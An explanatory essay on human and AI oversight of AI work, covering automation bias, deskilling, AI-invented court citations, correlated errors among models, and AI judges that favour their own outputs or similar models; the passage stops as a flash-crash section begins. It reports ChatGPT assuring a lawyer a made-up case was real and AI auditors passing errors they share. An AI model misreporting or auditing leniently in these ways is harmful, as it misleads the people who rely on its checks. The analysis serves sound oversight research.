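An AI auditor can choose which contracts a lawyer reads, but the lawyer still has to recognise a bad one. Other safeguards also depend on people to notice that an explanation makes no sense, mark the answers in a test, or decide whether a manager took reasonable steps. Reviewers who know enough to find an error can still miss it if they trust the machine and don't look hard, which is automation bias. Others miss errors because they have lost the skill to find them or never acquired it, which is deskilling. Deskilling is harder to reverse, because a firm can change how its reviewers work within weeks but may need years to train new ones.

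### What automation leaves for people

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes how engineers automated what they could in factories and aircraft cockpits and left operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. An operator might watch a plant run itself for months, then have to take over when something unusual went wrong. That takes more skill than running the plant on an ordinary day, but the operator has had less practice. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they learn what works by trying it and seeing the result. Former manual operators were running the automated plants of the time, and Bainbridge reports a concern that later generations would not have their skills.

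Bainbridge also doubted that people can watch a reliable machine effectively. Even highly motivated people can't pay proper attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write numbers down without noticing what they are. Bainbridge calls it "an impossible task" to monitor a computer that a firm installed because it makes better decisions than people, since the operator has no good basis for overruling it.

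Someone who watches a trading agent place orders all day is in much the same position. A lawyer who reviews a contract is better off, since she can read at her own pace and checking a clause can be easier than writing one. But people also overlook more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search pictures of cluttered objects for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading contracts is a different task, but if rarity has a similar effect there, lawyers will catch a smaller share of the errors as AI drafts improve and errors become rarer.

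### Accepting wrong advice

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with AI generally did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, and to produce worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) highlights an experiment on spotting fake reviews, in which the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%.

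Most of these experiments used systems much weaker than today's, so they are a poor guide to how people work with current models. But simple arithmetic explains why adding a reviewer can make things worse. Suppose an AI system is right in a share a of cases. A reviewer corrects a share f of its wrong outputs, but also spoils a share b of its right ones. The review improves the results only if

(1 − a) × f > a × b

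Of the firm's 10,000 AI-drafted contracts, 100 contain a serious error. If its lawyers correct half of the bad contracts, they remove 50 errors. If they also introduce a serious error into 1% of the 9,900 good ones, they add 99. To reduce the total number of errors, they would have to introduce one into fewer than about one good contract in 200. The firm could reduce this risk by asking a second person to confirm each correction.

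*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews experiments in which doctors received wrong advice. In one, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms along with ratings they believed came from a new AI system. The researchers made the first ten ratings correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggested rating was correct, but 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced group fell from 82% to 46%. Real screening systems are wrong much less often, and no patient's health depended on the answers, so the effect in hospitals may be smaller or larger.

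People can also become less watchful when AI fails to flag a problem. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. The study was small and included unusually many AI errors, but its result is worrying for contract work. If an AI tool highlights six problems in a supply agreement but misses the lack of a fallback price index, a lawyer may be less likely to notice that gap than if she had worked without the tool.

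Experiments on business and programming tasks have found similar problems. In the one closest to finance, a 2023 study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, management consultants analysed a business case chosen because GPT-4 would probably get it wrong. Consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. Sisodia concludes that analysts need to learn when AI is likely to fail. Neil Perry and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks in 2022. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. In another experiment by Dell'Acqua, 181 recruiters assessed job applications with AI help. Recruiters with a very good AI system put in less effort and assessed the applications less accurately than those with a worse system.

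Doctors can also trust AI too little. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Nobody measured why the doctors gained so little from it. Telling people to be more sceptical of AI could therefore lead them to accept fewer of its wrong answers but reject more of its correct ones.

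### Invented cases in court

Lawyers have signed court filings that cite cases invented by AI. In the best-known example, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023. One of the lawyers had used ChatGPT for research and asked it whether a case was real, and it answered yes. The other signed the filing without checking the cases. By the end of 2025, a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed hundreds of court decisions about AI-invented material.

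Automation bias, along with haste, explains these lawyers' mistakes better than deskilling does, because anyone with access to a legal database can look up a case in a few minutes. The same weakness can affect the people meant to catch the error. In 2025 a retired judge handling a dispute in a California insurance case wrote that he had been persuaded, or at least intrigued, by the authorities cited in a brief until he looked them up and found that some did not exist.

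We can't calculate an error rate from the known cases, because nobody knows how many filings used AI and were correct. Courts are also unusually good at exposing invented citations, since the other side has a reason to check every citation and can look each one up in a database. If an AI system leaves a necessary clause out of a contract, the error is harder to catch because there is no citation to look up.

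AI tools that retrieve real sources can help limit invented citations. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues compared law students who worked without AI with students who used one of two AI tools. Both tools improved the quality of several assignments, but students who used OpenAI's o1-preview, which relied on what it had learned in training, submitted more invented material than students without AI. Students who used a legal tool that retrieved real sources submitted about as little as those without AI.

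### When explanations help reviewers

Showing reviewers an AI system's reasons may not stop them from accepting wrong answers. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations on how well people and AI performed together. A 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues suggests why. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative and answered questions from the American law school admission test, with advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their performance, but adding explanations did not improve it further. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

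Explanations can be more useful if they make an answer easier to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 731 people who had to solve mazes with help from a simulated AI system. People relied less on wrong advice when checking the explanation took little effort compared with solving the maze themselves, and when they stood to earn more for a correct answer.

Like an AI auditor's warning, an explanation is therefore most useful when it points to something the reviewer can inspect, such as two clauses that contradict each other. A page of fluent reasons why a contract protects the client well may make the lawyer more confident without helping them find errors. A trading agent's persuasive account of why a share will rise may have the same effect.

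Sánchez suggests a similar reason why AI has helped doctors more with images than with open-ended diagnosis. When an AI system marks a suspicious spot, a doctor can look at it immediately. In a Swedish breast-screening trial with about 106,000 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. It also reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI, so the reduced workload did not seem to cause more missed cancers. This trial is much larger than the experiments on automation bias, and it studied real patients rather than planted errors. It is strong evidence that experts can do better overall with AI even if it sometimes misleads them.

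Combining several people with several AI systems can also help. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a study of more than 2,100 short case descriptions and five AI models. Groups with both people and AI were the most accurate, particularly on open-ended questions. The researchers combined the diagnoses by calculation, so nobody had to decide whether to trust anyone else's answer. This method would be hard to apply to contracts because there is no sensible way to average two drafts.

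### Learning with AI

The experiments above all tested people who already had some skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn a new skill less well when AI helps them. They recruited 52 programmers who did not know Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once, and gave them 35 minutes to complete two coding exercises with it. Half of the programmers, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant based on GPT-4o that was able to write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

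The group with AI scored about four points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap that Shen and Tamkin report as 17%. The AI group did not finish significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. The group without AI made more errors while working, typically three compared with one, and had to fix them unaided, so its members got more practice in finding faults.

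How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

| What they did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly asked AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Had AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
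| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |

These groups are tiny, and because participants chose how to use the assistant, the ones who asked good questions may already have been better programmers. The comparison between the two randomly assigned halves is more reliable, but the experiment took only about an hour, and participants had less reason to learn Trio than they would in a real job. Anthropic, where Shen and Tamkin did the work, calls the participants "mostly junior", although over half had at least seven years' coding experience. The study therefore shows that even experienced programmers can learn less about an unfamiliar tool when AI helps them, but not that they lose skills they already have. Shen and Tamkin expect agents, which leave people less to do than a chat assistant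 does, to reduce learning further.

Studies of students also suggest that the design of an AI tool affects how well people later work without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a trial with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Students who could use GPT-4 freely did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI. Students whose version gave hints instead of solutions did 127% better in practice, and their exam results were not detectably worse than those of students who had never used AI. In another trial, with 211 people, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores, mostly for those who asked it to explain concepts. Fan thinks the evidence does not yet support any claim about the effect on whole populations.

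### Experts who stop practising

The best-known evidence that experts lose skills after using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, so a common measure of quality is the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres began using AI that marks possible growths on the screen, but switched it off on some days. In examinations without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before AI was introduced and 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

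This study compared two periods, so something else could have changed between them. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the patients differed and that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. If doctors were busier in the second period and hurried, they would have found fewer adenomas without losing any skill. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for some differences between the patients, and the fall in detection remained.

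A Norwegian trial did not find a similar fall. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had AI. After they stopped, their rate was 36.3%, which was not significantly different from their starting rate once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

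The Norwegian results are reassuring, but less precise than they look. Their margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The Polish margin of error runs from a fall of 1.6 percentage points to one of 10.5. Both studies are therefore compatible with a modest loss of skill, despite their different conclusions. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 editorial, describes a third study, which followed doctors at one centre for three years and found no decline in their performance in examinations without AI. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. Developers of the AI system were among the researchers, and none of the doctors was a beginner.

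The studies suggest that experts do not inevitably lose their skills within months, but the evidence is weaker for lawyers and programmers. The colonoscopy doctors still handled the camera and looked at every image themselves, whereas a lawyer with an AI draft skips much of the drafting. A hospital can also notice a decline by calculating its detection rate every month, but a legal department has no comparable figure because nobody knows how many gaps its contracts contain.

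### How lawyers and analysts learn

The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes experts who get worse from beginners who never become good. Cline argues in *Who Learns to Think Like a Lawyer?* that beginners are the greater worry in law. Junior lawyers learn by writing a draft, getting it back heavily corrected and trying again. They learn to notice a missing authority partly because they once left one out. If AI writes the first draft, they have to review it without the experience that reviewing requires. Their supervisors may not notice, because AI tends to improve the weakest people's work most. In a trial Cline cites, GPT-4 made law students' work much faster and slightly better, and the least skilled students gained most in quality.

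Cline argues, without new data, that a competent AI draft is worse for learning than no draft. That is probably too strong, since the programmers who questioned AI-written code until they understood it did very well on the quiz, though there were only two of them. Contract lawyers also rarely start from a blank page. Ken Adams, who wrote a widely used manual on contract language, complains in Adams Drafting's *Does Contract-Drafting AI Present the Same Risks As Medical AI?* that generations of lawyers have copied clauses on faith from old contracts of doubtful quality. AI may therefore worsen an existing weakness. Adams would prefer software that makes lawyers work through the main choices in a deal and then produces clear text that matches those choices, which would leave lawyers the part of drafting that requires the most thought.

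In finance, Sisodia describes an "AI apprenticeship paradox". Beginners gain most from AI help, but they have traditionally learned by doing the tasks that AI is taking over, such as reconciling accounts or building a first valuation. Firms may also hire fewer beginners. Sisodia cites US payroll data showing that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers. The data do not cover finance separately, and other causes may have contributed to the fall.

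A firm can cut back on training for years before it runs short of experts. Suppose a legal department has 40 experienced lawyers, loses two a year, and needs eight years to train a replacement. If it stops hiring juniors today, those already in training will fill the vacancies and keep the number at 40 for eight years. Ten years after that, it will have 20. Its managers could save money on juniors for the first eight years without seeing the quality of review fall.

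### Remedies

Reviewers can commit to a judgement before they see the AI system's answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two similar methods in 2021 with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. With these methods, people followed wrong advice less often than when they were simply shown the AI system's advice and an explanation, but they still sometimes followed it. They liked the most helpful methods least. In a 2022 experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists examined X-rays. Those who had to record their own findings first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong, and took no longer. Judging first therefore makes reviewers more independent, but it doesn't necessarily make them better at telling good advice from bad.

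Before opening an AI draft of a ten-year supply agreement, a lawyer could use this method by listing what the agreement needs to cover, such as what happens if the price index disappears. Checking the draft against her own list would make an omission easier to see.

General training in the weaknesses of AI may not be enough for people to find its errors. Sánchez reports a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Half received advice from a language model, with serious errors planted in the advice for three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than the doctors who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

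Planted errors can keep reviewers alert as well as test them. Airports show security staff artificial images of weapons in real luggage. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed fewer rare targets after short sessions with frequent targets and immediate feedback. Sisodia recommends giving finance students AI-written memos with planted errors in the numbers, citations and interpretation, as part of a training programme that is still untested. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often just to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. A firm can largely avoid this by telling staff that some documents are tests and revealing the answers afterwards. It must also keep test documents from reaching clients.

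A firm could use the results to judge whether its reviewers save more than they cost. In the earlier contract example, reviewers who catch less than 40% of errors cost everyone more than they save. If the firm's lawyers found 14 of 40 planted errors, they would have caught 35%. But with so few errors, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 50%, so the firm would need to repeat the test before deciding to replace or retrain them.

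Regular practice without AI is the most direct remedy for fading skills. Bainbridge proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. Airlines have faced the same problem for decades. Cline cites research in which how well pilots flew manually depended on how recently they had practised rather than on their total hours. Cline also cites guidance from the US aviation regulator that encourages manual flying.

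Practice without AI has to include the thinking as well as the routine tasks. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised it. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, working out what to do next and recognising failed instruments. For a lawyer, the harder task is deciding what could go wrong in a deal, so retyping standard clauses would be of little use as practice.

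Such practice need not be very expensive. If a first draft takes a lawyer a day without AI, having each lawyer in a department of 20 write ten a year would take 200 working days, which costs roughly one extra lawyer's salary. Nobody has tested whether ten drafts a year is enough, and a rival that skips them will have slightly lower costs.

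## Whether AI auditors miss the same errors

A firm that doesn't want to pay for practice drafts could rely more on AI auditors, which don't tire or need practice. But if an auditor was trained on much the same text as the system it checks, their errors may be correlated, meaning that both go wrong on the same cases more often than they would by chance. The auditor would then miss some of the drafting system's mistakes.

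### What shared errors cost

Suppose an AI system writes 10,000 loan reports and makes a serious error in 5% of them, or 500. If an auditor misses 10% of errors, 50 faulty reports get through, which is 0.5% of the total. If shared training makes it miss 60% of this system's errors, 300 get through, or 3%. A second auditor helps only if it misses different errors:

| | Faulty reports left after one auditor | After a second auditor |
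|---|---|---|
| Each auditor misses 10% of errors, independently | 50 | 5 |
| Both auditors miss the same 60% | 300 | 300 |

A vendor could truthfully advertise that the auditor in the second row catches 90% of errors, if that was its score on errors that people had made or planted. But the firm needs to know what share of its own drafting system's errors the auditor catches, which may be much lower.

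When auditors miss the same errors, a firm can also underestimate how many remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next, and a firm can estimate the number of errors similarly by counting how many two auditors both find. Suppose a batch of documents contains 100 errors and each auditor finds 60. If the auditors are independent, they will have about 36 of these in common, and the firm can estimate the total as 60 × 60 / 36 = 100. If they share blind spots, they might have 54 in common, and the estimate would be 60 × 60 / 54, or about 67. Together they would have found 66 different errors, so the firm would think about one remained when there were 34.

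### How researchers measure shared mistakes

Two accurate systems agree most of the time because both are usually right. If each is right on 90% of questions and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. A measure of shared errors has to allow for the agreement that comes from accuracy alone.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to questions they both got wrong. In one dataset, 71 models answered questions with three wrong options each. The average pair chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. In a larger dataset of 349 models, where most questions had nine wrong options, the average pair did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

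How often two AI systems give the same wrong answer matters if one audits the other by answering the question separately and comparing answers. Suppose the auditor is wrong on half of the questions that the other system got wrong. If their wrong answers match a third of the time, the auditor approves about 17% of the other system's errors. If they match 60% of the time, it approves 30%.

Some of this agreement may be harmless. A question can have one especially tempting wrong option, which people would choose too. The answer key can also be wrong. In 2024, Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues estimated that about 6% of the questions in MMLU, the test behind the 60% figure, contain errors. A model that scores 90% on MMLU is marked wrong on only 10% of questions, so many of the wrong answers that two such models share could be mistakes in the test.

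Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use all the questions and subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of five-option questions correctly. If they are independent, both are right on 64% of questions and both are wrong on 4%. They choose the same wrong option on a quarter of that 4%, which adds 1%, so their expected agreement is 65%. If they actually agree on 86%, their similarity is (0.86 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.6. A score of 0 means the models agree only as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means they always agree. The full measure also uses the probability a model gives to each option, so a 51% to 49% split between two options doesn't count as a firm choice of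 either.

Goel and colleagues applied this measure to 130 models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions could explain only a little of this. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

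If this trend continues, AI auditors will become less independent just as people find it harder to check the work themselves. But more accurate models also make fewer errors, so the number that auditors miss may still fall. For example, if a system's error rate drops from 5% to 1% while the auditor's miss rate rises from 10% to 40%, the share of all outputs that contain an undetected error drops from 0.5% to 0.4%. The models in both studies are also old by now. Mistakes in the answer keys could explain some of the trend, because the best models are the most likely to agree on a correct answer that the key counts as wrong.

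### Auditors that favour their own work

An AI judge is an auditor that gives a score or verdict instead of a list of faults. Researchers often find that such judges show self-preference, which *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines as a tendency to favour their own outputs over those of other models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a model may rate its own text higher simply because the text is better, so self-preference is hard to measure.

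One way to check whether an AI judge favors its own answers is to compare its scores with those of other judges. By that standard, *UDA* (2025) found that judges' ratings of their own answers on one test ranged from 38% too low to 90% too high. Self-preference is therefore common but not universal, so a firm can't assume that its own auditor has it. The other judges may share a bias, though, and the comparison would then hide it.

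Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues ran a firmer test in 2025, using mathematics, factual and coding questions with known answers. Strong models preferred their own answers largely because those answers were right. But they were also more likely than weaker models to prefer their own answers when those answers were wrong. Having the models reason at length before judging reduced this problem.

Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that models could often distinguish their own summaries from those written by people or other models. When further training made a model better at this, its preference for its own summaries also grew. This suggests that hiding the author's name is not enough to prevent this bias, since a model judging the summaries may respond to their style.

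Goel and colleagues tested whether using a different model as the judge solves the problem. Nine judges marked answers from 39 models as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. For example, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of those from a large model in Meta's Llama family. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%, so the judge ranked the worse model first.

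A judge without the correct answer compares what it reads with the answer it would have given, so it passes answers that contain the same mistake. This can happen even if the judge has no preference for a particular author. Kim and colleagues found that this made judges overrate less accurate models and underrate those more accurate than themselves, since a judge marks down right answers that conflict with its own wrong ones. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a GPT-based judge might approve medical text containing errors that GPT models generally fail to recognise. A bank that buys its drafting tool and its auditor from the same company runs a similar risk.

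### Finding a fault and judging quality

Correlated errors do less damage when an AI auditor looks for definite faults, because its warnings are easier to confirm than its approvals. Shared blind spots make the auditor miss some faults, but the faults that are confirmed are still real.

Shared errors are harder to discover in an auditor's judgments of quality, such as whether a contract is well balanced or an investment plan is sound. AI models have sometimes made such judgments poorly.

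*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI can judge AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researcher 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would do so 77% of the time.

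Most of the other models did no better than chance. Random guessing on all 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even Fable 5's result is only narrowly better than guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were then among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, the test can't reliably show which of two models is the better judge.

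The models' mistakes were partly systematic. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals shifted, by up to 25 percentage points, the probability some models gave to one being better. The models also gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so its overall score implies that it was right on only about four of the other 18. When the researchers removed the question, models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs.

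The comparison with people is not straightforward. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Readers of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the models could not discuss the proposals. One of the researchers behind the test replied that it might be fairer to say models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. The researchers also spent little time on each proposal. Nobody yet knows which proposals would have led to good research, so the test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong.

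AI does much better when an experiment produces a score. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research and had a separate AI agent run the experiments they designed. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same result as the best human expert with less than half the computing power. This task differs from judging a proposal because the model gets the results of an experiment and can try something else if it failed. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar divide in political science, where the newest models designed better studies than a leading researcher's published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions.

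Anthropic relied on this difference when it set AI agents to work on reducing particular failures in other models. It considered this comparatively safe because it could test each fix against an objective benchmark instead of relying on a fallible person's judgment. A bank could similarly rely more on an AI auditor to check the interest calculations in a loan agreement than to decide whether the agreement is fair. A missing price index in a ten-year supply agreement falls between these two cases. A lawyer can easily confirm the omission once the auditor points it out, but to notice it, the auditor has to judge what the agreement needs.

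### Who audits the auditor

If another AI system audits the auditor, that system needs auditing too, as in Christiano's story about factories and their auditors. At some point, the result has to be checked in a way that does not depend on another model's assessment, such as comparing it with a known answer, running the program or having a person read the document.

Financial auditors face a related problem because the companies they audit pay them, and an auditor who raises too many objections may lose a client. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year, after its accounts had concealed large debts. In 2002 the US Congress restricted the other services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB),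 which inspects auditors' work.

In 2023, the inspectors concluded that in 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. They deliberately chose some of the riskier audits, and weak evidence does not mean that a company's accounts were wrong. But without inspections, few people outside the accounting firms would know about these weaknesses.

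An experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how much the way auditors are paid can matter. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) arranged for some factories to have randomly assigned auditors, paid at a fixed rate from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate reports. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so its results don't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

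The companies that sell AI auditors have a motive to keep their clients, even though the auditors themselves don't. A client can also choose a lenient auditor without bribing anyone. If one product flags 300 contracts a year and another flags 30, and lawyers charge £200 to review each one, the reviews will cost £60,000 with the first product and £6,000 with the second. A manager may choose the second because it seems to give fewer false alarms. If most of the losses from the errors it misses fall on other people, the firm may never discover its mistake.

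Paying auditors centrally or using a public inspector could reduce this conflict of interest, but neither would make the auditor's errors independent of the drafting system's. An AI auditor from a company with no ties to the bank may still have been trained on the same text as the bank's drafting system, and so may miss the same errors. Conversely, an auditor that misses quite different errors may come from a vendor that is eager to please the bank.

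Inspectors could test an AI auditor more thoroughly than they can test an accounting firm. The PCAOB can't ask an accounting team to repeat last year's audit 1,000 times, but an inspector could run an AI auditor on thousands of secret cases with known answers and publish its miss rate. The result would be useful to every firm that used the same version. The inspector would still need cases that resemble each firm's work, and would have to repeat the test after updates.

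### Making auditors more independent

The cheapest remedy is to buy the auditor from a different developer. This avoids the most obvious kind of self-preference but may otherwise achieve little. Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average in one dataset and 42% in another. Two models from the same company were only about 2 and 7 percentage points more likely to do so, respectively, after allowing for accuracy and other factors. The study also found that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models. A customer could have bought both believing they were independent.

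Adding more models doesn't help much if they make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each item had 100 human judgments, so the results depend less on a single, possibly mistaken answer key. The nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member. A standard formula shows why. If n votes have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

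n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. With ρ at 0.39, nine judges are worth 2.2 votes, and even 1,000 would be worth only about 2.6.

Lower correlation doesn't guarantee that fewer errors get through, either. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that combining models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors but did not reduce the blind spot. For example, suppose one pair of auditors each miss 10% of errors, another pair each miss 20%, and in both pairs 6% of errors get past both auditors. The correlation between misses is about 0.56 for the first pair and 0.13 for the second, even though the same share of errors gets through. A firm choosing between pairs of auditors should therefore compare the share of errors that gets past both.

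Even people working separately make some of the same mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of the same program and ran each on a million test cases. Most versions were very reliable, but they failed on the same test cases far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, so choosing different developers won't make their errors completely independent.

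AI judges that use different methods can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of AI judge. The language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors that one decision model made. Both kinds of judge may have had similar training or read instructions too literally, but some of the apparent errors could reflect disagreement among the people who set the standard.

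A check that doesn't depend on a model's judgment is more useful than another AI auditor. A program can recalculate the interest in a loan report, look up a cited case in a database or run code on known inputs. The program may have bugs, but there is no reason to expect them to reproduce the drafting system's errors. A firm that can write such a check should usually do so before paying for another AI auditor.

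Giving the auditor better information can also help. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge flagged a faulty answer once it could see the three source passages. An auditor that sees only a finished contract requiring payment within 30 days can't know that the two companies agreed on 60. If it also had the emails in which they agreed the terms, it could compare them with the contract. This kind of miss doesn't come from shared training, so it's relatively easy to fix.

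A firm can test how well its AI auditors work by planting errors, provided they resemble real ones. Programmers have long tested their checks by making small changes to code, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to". In 2014, René Just and colleagues examined 357 real software faults and found that such changes were a good substitute for 73% of them. A firm can make planted errors more like its drafting system's own by collecting mistakes that people have found in the system's work and hiding them in new documents. But this collection will contain few of the errors that both people and auditors tend to miss.

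Once a firm has measured an auditor's detection and false-alarm rates, it can correct the auditor's counts. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds these rates into its estimates instead of treating an AI judge's verdicts as the truth. The simplest version of the correction is

true error rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the earlier contract example, the auditor flagged 3% of contracts, caught 60% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged about 2.4% of the good ones. The formula correctly gives an error rate of about 1%. But if the auditor catches 60% of planted errors and only 30% of real ones, the same 3% flag rate means that about 2% of contracts are bad, twice the firm's estimate.

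To find out, the firm needs people to read a random sample of what the auditor approved. Suppose they read 500 approved loan reports. They should find two or three faulty ones if the auditor misses 10% of errors, and about 15 if it misses 60%. A sample of this size can reveal a serious blind spot even if nobody thought to plant that kind of error, and the firm can use the errors found to test its next auditor. But the readers must be able to recognise the errors, and a lawyer who learned from the same standard contracts as the AI may also overlook a missing clause.

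## Whether sound individual systems make a sound market

Similar AI systems can together cause a market crash even if each one was tested properly and would pass an audit. A fund that sells a share on bad news may be acting sensibly. But if twenty funds with similar models sell it in the same minute, they may run out of buyers, and the price can fall much further than the news justifies.

Large firms still rarely let AI trade alone, so the best-documented failures involve older software.

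### The flash crash of May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within 36 minutes. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, quote the official timeline, which the SEC drew up with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator:

1. At 2:32 pm a fund manager began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The price of an E-mini follows the S&P 500 share index, and the fund wanted to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
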